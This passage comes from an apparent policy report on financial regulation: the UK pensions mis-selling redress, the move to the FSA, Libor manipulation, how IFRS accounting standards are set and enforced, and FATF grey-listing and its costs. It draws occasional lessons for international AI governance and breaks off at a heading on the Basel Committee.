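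In 1993 a report for the SIB suggested that firms had mis-sold as many as 1.5 million pensions and might owe £4 billion in compensation. In October 1994 the SIB told firms to review their sales. Firms had to put customers in the financial position they would have been in without the bad advice, according to Hansard's *Personal pension sales*. The PIA issued its own instructions in February 1995, as the Law Gazette reports. That year an association of independent advisers sued the regulators and lost, but its case delayed the review. By the first deadline, in December 1996, firms had dealt with only a tiny proportion of the most urgent cases.

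The Treasury then began publishing figures on each large firm's progress. By November 1998 firms had resolved more than three-quarters of the urgent cases. In February 1999 the PIA was satisfied with the efforts of all 41 major firms, and the Treasury stopped publishing the figures (Hansard (1999)).

Firms took until 2002 to deal with younger customers' cases. By then they had paid £11.8 billion in compensation, almost three times the first estimate (Griffiths 2002, *Cost of pension mis-selling reaches £11.8bn, says FSA*). Administration was expected to cost another £2 billion (Compliance Monitor, *Pensions review update*). Official figures from October 2002 show that firms had reviewed about 1.57 million cases, found losses in 1.1 million and compensated just over a million customers (Hansard, *Personal pensions sales*), some of whom had waited 14 years.

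Royal & Sun Alliance, one of the largest insurers, shows why redress took so long. In 1998 the PIA fined two of the group's companies a total of £225,000 for falling behind with their reviews. Two years later, PIA inspectors found that the group still had not identified everyone whose case it needed to review. Without that visit, it might have missed up to 13,500 investors and more than £32 million in compensation, according to the *FSA Disciplinary Notice* (2002) issued by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the statutory regulator that succeeded the SROs. The FSA fined the group £1.35 million but accepted that it had not set out to avoid paying.

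A fine of this size would have done little to deter a less honest firm. Suppose a firm owes its customers £32 million. If the regulator catches it withholding the money, it must pay £32.225 million, including a £225,000 fine. Paying promptly is therefore cheaper on average only if the regulator catches more than 99% of such failures. Across the whole review, regulators fined 346 firms a total of £9.6 million, an average of less than £28,000 each. Griffiths attributes these fines to the FSA, but most must have come from the PIA, since the FSA said in its notice that it had not fined a firm over the review before.

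The people responsible often paid nothing. Quentin Davies, a Conservative MP, complained in the 1998 debate that other policyholders paid 90% of the compensation at insurers with shareholders and all of it at insurers owned by their policyholders. Hewitt replied that the companies that had profited should pay, and that some of those at fault had lost their jobs.

### The single regulator of 2001

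In May 1997, less than three weeks after Labour won the general election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that a single statutory regulator would replace the SROs. He told Parliament that dividing responsibility between the SIB and the SROs was inefficient, confused investors and left it unclear who was accountable (Hansard (1997)). A single bank could have five regulators, and Brown argued that separate regulators no longer made sense because banks, insurers and securities firms were moving into one another's businesses.

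The self-regulators were replaced for other reasons too. Taylor points out in *Financial Services and Markets Act*, the second part of his history, that Brown was already preparing a bill to give the Bank of England control of interest rates, which could also move banking supervision out of the Bank. Regulators also wanted to punish market abuse with fines, because criminal cases were hard to win.

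Kenneth Clarke, Brown's Conservative predecessor, objected that the government had announced an upheaval without any details, and that banking, insurance and investment needed regulators with different skills. The SIB produced a plan within two months. Taylor, by then a professor of financial services, complained that the SIB seemed to have taken an ordinary SRO and "fed it on steroids" (Accountancy Age, *Judgement day*, 1997).

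The Securities and Investments Board (SIB) renamed itself the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in October 1997 and gained its full powers in December 2001, replacing nine regulatory bodies. The Insolvency Service's *Role Of The Financial Services Authority* explains that the FSA remained a private company and the industry still paid for it. But the Treasury appointed its board, and its power over firms came directly from statute and no longer depended on their membership of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO).

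### Libor

Self-regulation in British finance continued after the 2001 reform. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the banks' trade association, ran the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate (Libor), a set of daily interest rates meant to reflect what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on Libor, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012).

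Each working day a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow. The BBA's agent discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest. No bank had to show that it had borrowed at the rate it submitted. On a panel of 16 banks, eight submissions counted. If one of those eight banks lowered its submission by 0.08 percentage points and stayed in the middle group, the average fell by 0.01 points. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, a 0.01-point drop was worth $250,000.

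The Financial Services Authority's *FSA Internal Audit review of LIBOR Management Response* (2013) describes two ways in which banks abused this system. During the financial crisis, some banks submitted low rates to avoid looking short of money, a practice known as lowballing. Traders also asked for higher or lower submissions to make their own deals more profitable, and some colluded with traders at other banks. The FSA's investigators found such attempts by traders from 2005 to 2010.

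The British Bankers' Association (BBA) was badly placed to stop banks from manipulating Libor, since its members included the banks that submitted the rates. The law did not give the Financial Services Authority (FSA) power to regulate either the submission of rates or the running of Libor, so the FSA treated oversight as the BBA's job. When complaints about the rate grew in 2008, the BBA reviewed the process, according to the Bank of England (2012).

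The FSA's auditors later searched 17 million of its records from the crisis years. They found 26 communications that referred directly to possible or actual lowballing, including two telephone calls from Barclays in the spring of 2008, but nothing that would have alerted the FSA to the traders' schemes. The schemes came to light only after the FSA and an American regulator made banks search their own emails for evidence of lowballing. The FSA argued that catching the traders at the time might have required supervisors in many dealing rooms at once, and that regulators everywhere rely on firms to police themselves from day to day.

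In June 2012 regulators announced penalties of £290 million against Barclays, most of which went to American authorities. That was about 30 times the total fines paid by the 346 firms disciplined over the pensions review. The government then asked Martin Wheatley, a senior FSA official, to review Libor. He recommended keeping the rate, because abandoning it suddenly could disrupt the contracts that used it. But he wanted banks to back their submissions with real transaction data, a new administrator to replace the BBA, and the law to cover both the administrator and the banks. International Business Times' *Libor Fixing Scandal* quotes his verdict that governance of Libor had "completely failed". The British Bankers' Association (2012) itself called for more regulatory oversight and said it would support handing Libor over.

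The government accepted all ten of Wheatley's recommendations, and the new rules took effect in April 2013. A subsidiary of an exchange company took over Libor from the BBA in 2014. Regulators later phased it out in favour of rates calculated mainly from actual overnight loans, and the last Libor rates ended in 2024.

### Why the British system failed

Labour blamed the pensions scandal on self-regulation, arguing that industry members dominated the SROs' boards and held back enforcement. Taylor notes that this can be disputed, and that the SEC, Labour's favourite model, also relied on SROs. Libor fits Labour's explanation better, because the banks' association ran the rate with no regulator directly overseeing it.

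The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Does Britain need a financial regulator* argues that the 1986 system was never real self-regulation, because its SROs were monopolies that ultimately answered to the Treasury. The institute, a free-market think tank, says the private bodies that regulated investment markets before 1986 were very successful. Taylor's history supports it on one point, since the scandals that led to Gower's review included the collapse of an investment manager that a government department had regulated. But Taylor also says the older system depended on a small circle of firms with shared habits, and that the arrival of foreign firms was already breaking up this circle.

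Mis-selling also continued after the SROs were replaced. The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling regulation and redress* reports that firms paid £22.2 billion in compensation to more than 12 million payment protection insurance customers between April 2011 and November 2015. The FSA had regulated sales of this insurance since 2005, though many of the policies were older. Bad pension advice recurred too. The Financial Conduct Authority (2026), one of the FSA's successors, acknowledged that members of the British Steel pension scheme had received unsuitable advice to leave it. The Complaints Commissioner, who reviews complaints against the authority, records that former members accused it of acting too slowly.

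Splitting regulation among several bodies did some damage. Until 1994, two SROs oversaw sellers of the same pensions, and Hewitt blamed part of the delay in redress on the division of work between the SIB, which set the framework, and the SROs, which had to carry it out. But the PIA issued its instructions just four months after the SIB, in a review that lasted eight years. An international AI body would probably divide the work similarly, with one organisation writing standards and national bodies applying them, and would have to expect some delay of this kind.

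The weakness of the supervisor, the SIB, explains more. Taylor reports the argument that the SIB could only grant or refuse an SRO recognition, and that refusal was too drastic to use. This slightly understates its powers, because *Provisions of Financial Services Act 1986 coming into force* also lists a power to alter an SRO's rules. But that power was little help with pensions, because the rules were already adequate and firms were ignoring them.

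The pace of the review is the best evidence for this explanation. Firms did very little before 1997, then resolved most of the urgent cases in the next two years. The PIA was still in place, but the government was now pressing the regulators and publicly naming slow firms. Hewitt was hardly neutral when she gave the new government much of the credit, and part of the speed may reflect preparations that firms had already made. Even so, an SRO that had seemed ineffective got much better results once the government applied pressure.

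Replacing the SROs with a statutory regulator did not guarantee good supervision. The FSA later admitted "major regulatory failure" over Northern Rock and RBS, two banks the government had to rescue in the financial crisis. It blamed international capital rules and its own supervision. These failures are weak evidence on whether the SROs should have survived, because the Bank of England, not an SRO, had supervised banks before the FSA. They do count against Brown's case for a single regulator. During the crisis the FSA's managers put the survival of banks ahead of everything else, and later accepted that this had narrowed their response to the warnings about Libor. In 2013 Britain split the FSA in two, with one regulator for the soundness of banks and insurers and another for how firms treat customers and markets.

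## International accounting standards: private rules enforced by states

FINRA and the British SROs each regulated firms in one country, but the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes rules that companies follow in most of the world. These rules, the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), govern how a company measures and reports its profits, assets and debts. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to apply them, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some sources give 170, which is the number of jurisdictions profiled in the Foundation's *Use of IFRS Standards by jurisdiction*, including the United States and China, neither of which requires IFRS for its own companies.

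The IASB is a standards body rather than an SRO, because it has no member companies and cannot inspect a company's accounts or fine it for getting them wrong. It depends on states to turn its rules into law and to punish anyone who breaks them.

### Who runs the board and who pays

The IASB's members come from accountancy, investment, large companies, universities and public regulators. The trustees of the IFRS Foundation, a not-for-profit organisation created in 2001, appoint the members, raise the board's money and check that it follows its procedures. To save money, the trustees are cutting the board from 14 seats to 10 by the end of 2028. Most trustees have backgrounds in finance, business or government. In 2025 they included the treasurer of the World Bank and a former finance chief of the chemicals company BASF.

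A Monitoring Board of public authorities must approve every trustee of the IFRS Foundation. Its members include the SEC, the European Commission, China's finance ministry, the financial regulators of Japan, Britain, South Korea and Brazil, and IOSCO, the network of securities regulators. The trustees find the candidates, partly by advertising in The Economist, according to the foundation's *Appointment process*. The trustees also appoint the people who write the standards, so a government on the Monitoring Board that dislikes a standard has an indirect say in who writes them.

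The IASB had an income of £28.3 million in 2025. About 48% came from contributions by jurisdictions and 43% from revenue it earned, mainly by licensing its copyrighted standards. Companies, accounting firms and other donors gave most of the rest. The board ran a loss of £1.4 million, and the IFRS Foundation ranks funding as its biggest risk. A state can require its companies to use IFRS without paying anything towards writing them. FINRA doesn't have this problem, because brokers must pay its fees to stay in business.

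### From a draft to a company's accounts

IFRS 18, a new standard on how companies present their profits and losses, shows how long the ordinary process takes. Companies had been free to define "operating profit" in their own way, which made their results hard to compare. The IASB published a proposed common definition for comment in December 2019. It issued the final standard in April 2024, and companies must apply it to financial years that start in or after January 2027.

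The board debates its proposals in public meetings, publishes the papers beforehand and consults on every proposal. A committee of trustees checks that it follows these steps. Even small corrections go through this process. In early 2026, as companies prepared for IFRS 18, the board proposed a narrow amendment and took comments until 20 April. It shortened the comment period so that jurisdictions would have time to put the change into law, according to the IFRS Foundation's *National standard-setters newsletter March 2026* (2026).

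At this stage a standard still binds nobody. Some jurisdictions, including Australia, Hong Kong, New Zealand and South Korea, copy IFRS almost word for word into their national standards, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Who uses IFRS Standards* (2020). Others adopt one edition and fall behind on later ones. Venezuela was still using the 2008 edition and Myanmar the 2010 one, according to the same analysis.

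The European Union examines each standard separately under a regulation it passed in 2002. A private association, the European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), advises the European Commission on whether to accept it. A committee of member states then votes, and the Commission turns the standard into EU law unless the European Parliament or the member states' ministers object. The EU can also leave out part of a standard, an exclusion that accountants call a carve-out. Its best-known carve-out, from a rule on how banks account for hedges, affects fewer than two dozen banks out of about 8,000 listed companies that use IFRS.

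The company's staff then prepare the accounts, an outside auditor checks them, and a national regulator may review them after publication. The 2002 regulation required member states to take appropriate measures to ensure compliance but let them choose which. Some countries set up agencies that select companies' accounts for review without waiting for a complaint, and some raised the penalties for breaking the rules. If a German company misapplies IFRS 18, German authorities handle the case without the IASB. In the earlier condition for compliance, C < p × L, the IASB's rules largely determine the cost of obeying, C, while each state determines the chance of punishment, p, and its size, L.

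An international AI standard could spread the same way, but seven years from proposal to first use would be far too slow for rules on testing frontier models.

### Nine days in October 2008

The IASB can move much faster when a large enough jurisdiction insists. During the financial crisis, its standard for financial assets, IAS 39, required banks to value assets held for trading at current market prices. Banks could not later move an asset out of this category, so they had to report heavy losses as prices collapsed. American rules let banks reclassify such assets in rare circumstances, and European leaders complained that their banks were at a disadvantage.

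On 7 October 2008 EU finance ministers called for an end to any such difference in treatment (conclusions reproduced in Mondo Visione, 2008). The trustees let the IASB suspend its normal procedures. The board wrote an amendment in about a week without publishing a draft (The Philippine Star, *Reclassification of financial assets*, 2008) and issued it on 13 October. EFRAG skipped its own public consultation and gave its advice the next day (EFRAG, *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*). The member states' committee approved the change unanimously on 15 October (IAS Plus, *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7*, 2008), and it was EU law by 16 October.

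The amendment let banks move some assets out of the categories that required market prices. It applied from 1 July, so banks could backdate the move (IFRS Foundation, *Reclassification of Financial Assets (Amendments to IAS 39 and IFRS 7)*, 2008). Suppose a bank held a bond for trading that was worth €98 on 1 July and €80 on 30 September. Under the old rule, it would report a loss of €18 for the quarter. The amendment allowed the bank to decide in October, when it already knew how far prices had fallen, to treat the bond as having left the trading category on 1 July. It could then keep the bond in its accounts at about €98 and report no loss, unless the borrower seemed unlikely to repay.

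In *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39*, the audit firm Mazars found that 11 of the 12 European banks it studied had used the amendment to reclassify assets. They moved almost €111 billion out of the trading category and €190 billion out of another category that used market prices. This allowed them to avoid €13.5 billion in losses, although the assets were worth no more than before. Banks had to disclose extra information about what they had reclassified, so a careful investor could still find some of the losses.

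According to The Accountant, the IASB feared that the EU would act on its own if it did not amend IAS 39, perhaps by making further carve-outs from the standard. The board's chairman, David Tweedie, said it would not have made the change "had it not been for the crisis". The decision was defensible, since the amendment matched what American rules already allowed, and a refusal might have left Europe with its own version of the standard and the IASB with less influence over it. But to keep the standard uniform, the board let politicians decide its content.

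On 27 November the IASB published another amendment to clarify when reclassifications took effect. The European Commission (2009) did not adopt that one until the following year.

The Monitoring Board began work in 2009. American, European and Japanese regulators had called for a similar body in 2007, and the October 2008 episode strengthened the case for a formal link between the IASB and governments. IAS Plus' *Monitoring Board* describes the aim as more public accountability without impairing the independence of standard-setting. The Monitoring Board approves trustees, reviews their work and advises them, but it cannot veto standards. It would probably not prevent a repeat of 2008, because its members, including the European Commission, are the authorities most able to apply that kind of pressure.

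### Why the United States accepts IFRS only from foreigners

American companies use a different set of standards, US GAAP. Another private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes them under SEC oversight. Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States may use IFRS. They also had to show what their results would have been under US GAAP until 2007, when the SEC dropped that requirement for companies that follow the IASB's version of IFRS.

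The SEC has made allowances for foreign companies since 1935, on the premise that their home regulators already supervise them (Mondaq's *Foreign Private Issuers In 2026* (2026)). Accepting IFRS also made an American listing cheaper for foreign companies without imposing any cost on American ones. In 2012 the SEC's staff finished a long study of whether American companies should switch to IFRS, without recommending that they do so. Those companies faced large conversion costs, many American laws and contracts referred to US GAAP, and the staff had concerns about the IASB's funding and about uneven application of IFRS around the world.

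The SEC can also withdraw its acceptance. In September 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, warned that the SEC might review its 2007 decision if the IASB did not get "full, stable funding" (Thomson Reuters' *SEC may reconsider foreign companies' use of global accounting standards in US*, 2025). He was partly objecting to a second board that the IFRS Foundation had created to write standards for climate and other sustainability reporting. He said the foundation's standards should not become a "backdoor to achieve political or social agendas" (ESG Today's *SEC Chair Warns IFRS Foundation Over Support for International Sustainability Standards Board*).

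Atkins had a point about the money, since the accounting board ran a loss in 2025 while the sustainability board had a surplus of £2.5 million. But the foundation keeps the two boards' funding separate and has £49 million in reserves, so the accounting board is not close to collapse. The Americas supply only about a tenth of contributions to the accounting board, compared with about half from Europe. Atkins sits on the Monitoring Board, which gives him a formal say over the trustees as well as the power to make their standards less useful.

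State funding would not remove political pressure either. Federal law funds the FASB through fees on listed companies, yet Republicans in Congress have threatened its budget over new tax disclosure rules, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* reports.

So far the SEC has not carried out the threat. In December 2025 its chief accountant called for American and international standards to converge again, according to NYSSCPA, a society of New York accountants. The SEC's May 2026 proposals to lighten reporting applied mostly to American companies and left the rules for foreign companies alone for now (Mondaq, *SEC Delivers On Promise Of Reforms*). In August the foundation announced plans to strengthen both of its boards (Cohn 2026, *IFRS Foundation plans overhaul*).

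### Common rules and uneven enforcement

When dozens of countries adopted IFRS in the 2000s, many studies found that their stock markets improved. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) tested whether this was because some of those countries had begun to enforce their accounting rules properly at about the same time, rather than because better rules had produced better accounts.

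The study measured how easily investors could trade a company's shares, mainly by the gap between buying and selling prices. This gap tends to narrow when accounts are informative, because traders worry less that the other side knows something they don't. The data covered 56 countries from 2001 to 2009, with more than 600,000 quarterly observations of companies. To find out where enforcement had changed, Christensen and his co-authors surveyed securities regulators and senior accountants at PricewaterhouseCoopers. They treated a move to proactive reviews of company accounts as a key sign of real change.

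Companies published their first IFRS accounts in different quarters because their financial years ended at different times. This let the study separate the effect of the new accounts from general market movements. It could then compare places where only the rules changed, only enforcement changed, or both did.

| Group | New rules? | Tougher enforcement? | Did trading become easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
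| Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain | Yes | Yes, at the same time | Yes |
| Other EU countries | Yes | No, or at another time | No clear change when IFRS arrived |
| IFRS countries outside the EU | Yes | Not at the same time | No clear change when IFRS arrived |
| Companies in the first group that already used IFRS by choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first group, trading conditions improved by 18% to 23%, which saved investors an average of $350,000 to $1.5 million a year per company. Countries with strong legal systems that adopted IFRS without changing their enforcement saw little or no benefit. This suggests that good rules are not enough, even where courts and regulators are competent. The companies that already used IFRS provide even stronger evidence, because the main change for them was how closely someone checked their accounts.

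The study does not prove that enforcement caused the whole gain. Countries that toughened enforcement may have made other improvements too, such as better regulation of auditors, and deciding which changes counted as substantial took some judgement. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, thought that the same evidence, taken at face value, pointed to a role for both IFRS and enforcement. Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, note that the 2013 results leave open whether enforcement, IFRS or some unobserved factor was responsible. The study measured trading, not compliance, so it doesn't show whether a Finnish and a Greek company would record the same transaction in the same way.

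Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a shared AI standard would make models safer by itself. Accounting is a favourable case for common rules because companies must publish their accounts and an auditor checks them before the regulator does. A regulator checking a lab's safety tests would have neither advantage unless the law created it.

### Independent experts or accountable rule-makers

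The IFRS Foundation says its model works because no single jurisdiction or interest group has undue influence over it. There is a good case for this independence, because investors rely on the rules, while companies want rules that flatter their results and governments want rules that make their banks look healthy. The 2008 amendment is a fair example of the rules that companies and governments get when they have influence.

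The case against leaving accounting rules to a private body is that they affect how much profit a company can report, how strong a bank looks and which firms can borrow easily, yet nobody elected the people who write them. In their 2011 book *The New Global Rulers*, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that private international rule-making is a political contest with winners and losers. They say influence goes to those who hear about a proposal early and present a united position, which depends on how well a country's own institutions fit the international body. American companies had long dealt with the FASB, a single private board that worked much like the IASB. European companies came from many national systems and found it harder to influence the IASB. If Büthe and Mattli are right, open consultation does not give everyone an equal say, because a comment has much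 less influence once the main choices have been made.

In normal times, the IASB does well on what Schmidt and Wood call throughput legitimacy, because its meetings are open and anyone may comment. It does worse at giving affected people a voice, since commenting usefully on an accounting standard takes expertise that large companies and audit firms have and most small investors lack. In 2008, when the rules mattered most, it set aside its procedures, which were the strongest part of its claim to legitimacy.

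Endorsement by elected governments makes up for some of this, but mainly for jurisdictions large enough to threaten to leave. The EU got the amendment it wanted within a week, and the SEC's chairman can put pressure on the foundation with a speech. A small country can only accept the standards or reject them, and rejecting them may make it harder for its companies to raise money abroad.

The foundation is now turning to former public regulators for its leaders. In 2026 the trustees chose Sam Woods, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to chair the IASB, and Steven Maijoor, a former head of the EU's securities regulator, to chair the trustees from January 2027 (ESG Post's *IFRS Foundation appoints Steven Maijoor and Sam Woods to top leadership roles*). Their experience may reassure the authorities on the Monitoring Board, but it gives the companies and investors affected by the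 rules no more say in setting them.

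## The Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee: pressure without legal force

Unlike the IASB, which writes rules for companies, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision write standards for governments to apply. FATF's standards address money laundering, and the Basel Committee's address how much capital banks must hold. Both are networks of public authorities, not SROs, and neither can fine a country or strike down its laws. AI proposals borrow their methods, and some call for a FATF for AI. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) lists both bodies among the precedents for governing AI internationally, though it treats the choice of a model institution as less important than the functions needed.

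FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and a listed country can lose foreign money. The Basel Committee publishes grades, which have had much less effect on its largest members.

### How FATF evaluates a country

The G7 countries created FATF in 1989. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply its standards to most other countries. Its 40 recommendations set out what national laws should require, such as making banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. FATF checks the results through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries assess each country.

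*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the steps of a FATF evaluation. At least six months before the evaluators visit, FATF's secretariat agrees a timetable with the country. It then confirms a team of about five people, including at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement. The team studies the country's laws and records and spends about ten working days there. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting and decide its final text. Before that meeting, the country can dispute the draft, and outside reviewers comment on it.

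*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), describes the two sets of ratings that evaluators give each country. For each of the 40 recommendations, they rate the country's laws as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also rate how well the system works in practice as low, moderate, substantial or high on each of 11 outcomes. A country that requires companies to register their real owners could get a good legal rating and still do badly on effectiveness if nobody checks the names. FATF began focusing on effectiveness in 2012 and 2013, and gave it more weight in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025.

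A country with many serious failings normally has a year to fix the most important ones. If it does too little, FATF works out an action plan with it. Governments that commit to the plan go on the grey list, which FATF calls "jurisdictions under increased monitoring" (*grey list*, 2026), and those that refuse go on the black list. Countries can also come under review for blocking the publication of their evaluation or, rarely, because other countries nominate them.

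FATF asks all governments to make their banks carry out extra checks on business with black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures that restrict that business. In October 2026 it was calling for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and extra checks on Myanmar (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*). The grey list is longer, with 22 entries in February 2026 (Business Standard, *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list*). In June, FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026). In October it removed four more and added none, which left 18.

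A country that makes too little progress on its plan can move from the grey list to the black list, but in practice FATF often extends the deadline. FATF put Syria and Yemen on the grey list in February 2010, and both were still on it 16 years later.

### How banks turn a listing into a cost

A bank in a small country usually needs an account at a larger foreign bank, known as a correspondent bank, to make payments in dollars or euros. Correspondent banks can face large fines at home for handling criminal money, so their compliance software includes a risk rating for each country. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, many banks change these ratings only when FATF publishes its lists. A payment that used to go through automatically may then have to wait for an employee to check it. If the extra work costs more than the business brings in, the correspondent bank may close the account. Investors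 may also respond to the listing by putting their money elsewhere. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement".

FATF does not ask banks to go this far. The National Law Review points out that grey-listing alone does not require extra checks on every customer with a connection to the listed country, and that American banks' duties come from American law. But a bank that handles criminal money may be fined many times what it would lose in fees by dropping the customer. The grey list therefore gets much of its force from banks protecting themselves. An AI body that copied FATF would also need firms that a listed country depends on and that have their own reasons to be wary of it.

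Côte d'Ivoire recently went through the whole process. FATF put it on the grey list on 25 October 2024 after finding weaknesses in how it detected and prevented illicit transactions. The government agreed to an action plan covering financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. It then tightened supervision of banks, gave the authorities better information on who owned companies and prosecuted more money-laundering cases. On 19 June 2026 FATF decided the country had substantially completed its plan, and evaluators then visited to check that the reforms were working. FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire from the list on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* cautions that leaving the list does not guarantee cheaper borrowing or more foreign investment.

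Lebanon committed to its plan in the same month as Côte d'Ivoire, but two years later it was still on the list with ten areas left to work on, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«فاتف» تُبقي لبنان على «القائمة الرمادية» وتطالبه باستكمال إصلاحاته*. It has to show a sustained rise in money-laundering investigations, prosecutions and convictions, keep company ownership records up to date and get better at recovering stolen assets. Passing a law isn't enough to achieve any of these. FATF acknowledged that Lebanon was attempting the reforms amid social, economic and security problems.

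### What grey-listing costs a country

Kida and Paetzold studied how much foreign money a country loses when FATF lists it, using quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Missing data cut the main analysis to 81 countries, 28 of which had been on the list.

The difficulty is that many other things affect capital flows, including interest rates, commodity prices and a country's credit rating. With all their variations and combinations, Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. They chose among them with a machine-learning technique called lasso, which looks for the coefficients that minimise

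average squared error + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values)

The second term is a penalty for complexity. As λ rises, the coefficients of variables that explain little shrink to zero, which removes those variables from the model. Kida and Paetzold ran lasso once to find variables that predicted capital flows and again to find variables that predicted grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression of capital flows on grey-listing and every variable that either search had selected. Searching twice makes the model less likely to leave out a variable that causes both a listing and a fall in investment.

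Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an estimated 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% of quarterly GDP or more. For a country that produces $80 billion a year, or $20 billion a quarter, the total fall would mean about $1.5 billion less foreign money each quarter around the time of the listing.

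That is a very large effect. During the global financial crisis, only about a quarter of emerging and developing economies had a worse quarterly fall. But the estimate should be treated with caution, because quarters around a listing made up only 0.7% of the data. It also varies with the number of quarters counted as part of the event, from 4.8% with the narrowest window to 8.2% with the widest. And it is a poor guide to how long the damage lasts, because Kida and Paetzold left out the four quarters after each event. A simpler analysis in the same paper shows inflows falling sharply and then recovering.

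The regression could also attribute the effects of a local crisis to a grey-listing that happened at the same time. It removes shocks that hit every country in the same year, but it measures domestic conditions with a one-year lag. The paper's list of dates shows that FATF grey-listed 23 countries in February 2010 alone, including Greece, whose debt crisis was just breaking. Greece dropped out of some versions of the analysis for lack of data, but lesser-known crises elsewhere could distort the result in the same way.

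Most other studies find smaller effects. Kida and Paetzold cite Kudrle, who found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, and Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad. Lagarda and Verastegui used similar methods on data running up to 2024 for 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list, and found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $260 million to $520 million a quarter for the $80 billion economy. They also compared flows immediately before and after FATF published a listing and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This comparison misses money that left earlier because investors expected the listing.

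Their results have weaknesses too. When they controlled only for fixed differences between countries and for events common to all of them, they could not distinguish the effect on bank inflows from zero. They could do so only after adding financial control variables. Their main estimates of capital flows also showed an increase in money leaving the country, whereas Kida and Paetzold's earlier study found a decrease.

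The smaller estimate seems more plausible for a typical country because it uses more listings and more recent data. Even so, Lagarda and Verastegui put the total cost at about 1% of a year's GDP, or $800 million in the example. That is a large L in the earlier condition for compliance, C < p × L, for a government whose cost of obeying is mostly hiring inspectors and prosecutors. Some of the cost continues after the country complies, since only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned after delisting, and correspondent banks seem to close accounts faster than they reopen them.

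None of this shows that grey-listing reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say they measured financial pressure, not crime. Some transactions may have moved from banks to cryptocurrency or informal transfer networks, where authorities find them harder to trace.

### Paper compliance, charities and poor countries

A government that wants to get off FATF's list quickly has a reason to adopt whatever reforms evaluators can easily see. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Repeat listings offer some support for this argument. Nine countries appear twice in Kida and Paetzold's table of listings from 2000 to 2017, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the Philippines. Panama was on the list from 2000 to 2001, from 2014 to 2016 and again in 2021. But FATF also made its tests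 harder over those years, so some countries may have returned because the standard rose rather than because their reforms were superficial.

Charities have suffered from the way governments and banks apply the standards. FATF requires countries to protect charities from abuse by terrorist groups, and some governments have used this to justify restricting organisations they dislike. FATF acknowledged the problem in a 2021 review of the unintended effects of its standards, and in 2023 rewrote its recommendation on charities to call for measures focused on those at real risk. It now tells Lebanon to supervise high-risk charities without disrupting their legitimate work, and warns governments not to block aid or family remittances to Myanmar. These warnings do little to change a bank's incentives, because a small charity working in a war zone pays few fees and takes a lot of checking. A study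 by De Koker and colleagues, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, also links grey-listing to less development aid and less lending by international institutions.

Poor countries have more trouble meeting the standards and less say in writing them. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that evaluators had rated 84% of assessed outcomes in the least developed countries as low (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). This suggests that the standards require courts, registries and trained investigators that many of these countries cannot afford. Most of the least developed countries take part in FATF only through its regional bodies, while the founding members were the G7, the European Commission and eight other rich countries.

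FATF has tried to lighten this burden. Since 2024 it has generally put the least developed countries under review only if they pose a significant risk. In October 2026 it also agreed to introduce assessments for low-capacity countries, focused on the reforms likely to matter most, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*. Neither change gives these countries a vote.

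FATF has listed some of its own members, including Argentina, Greece and Turkey, but never a G7 country. In 2016 evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, one of FATF's central requirements, but FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law in 2021 to make companies report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF's members adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December. A bad result is very unlikely to have the same consequences as it would for Côte d'Ivoire, because foreign banks need access to dollars far more than American banks need access to foreign banks.

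### How the Basel Committee's standards become law

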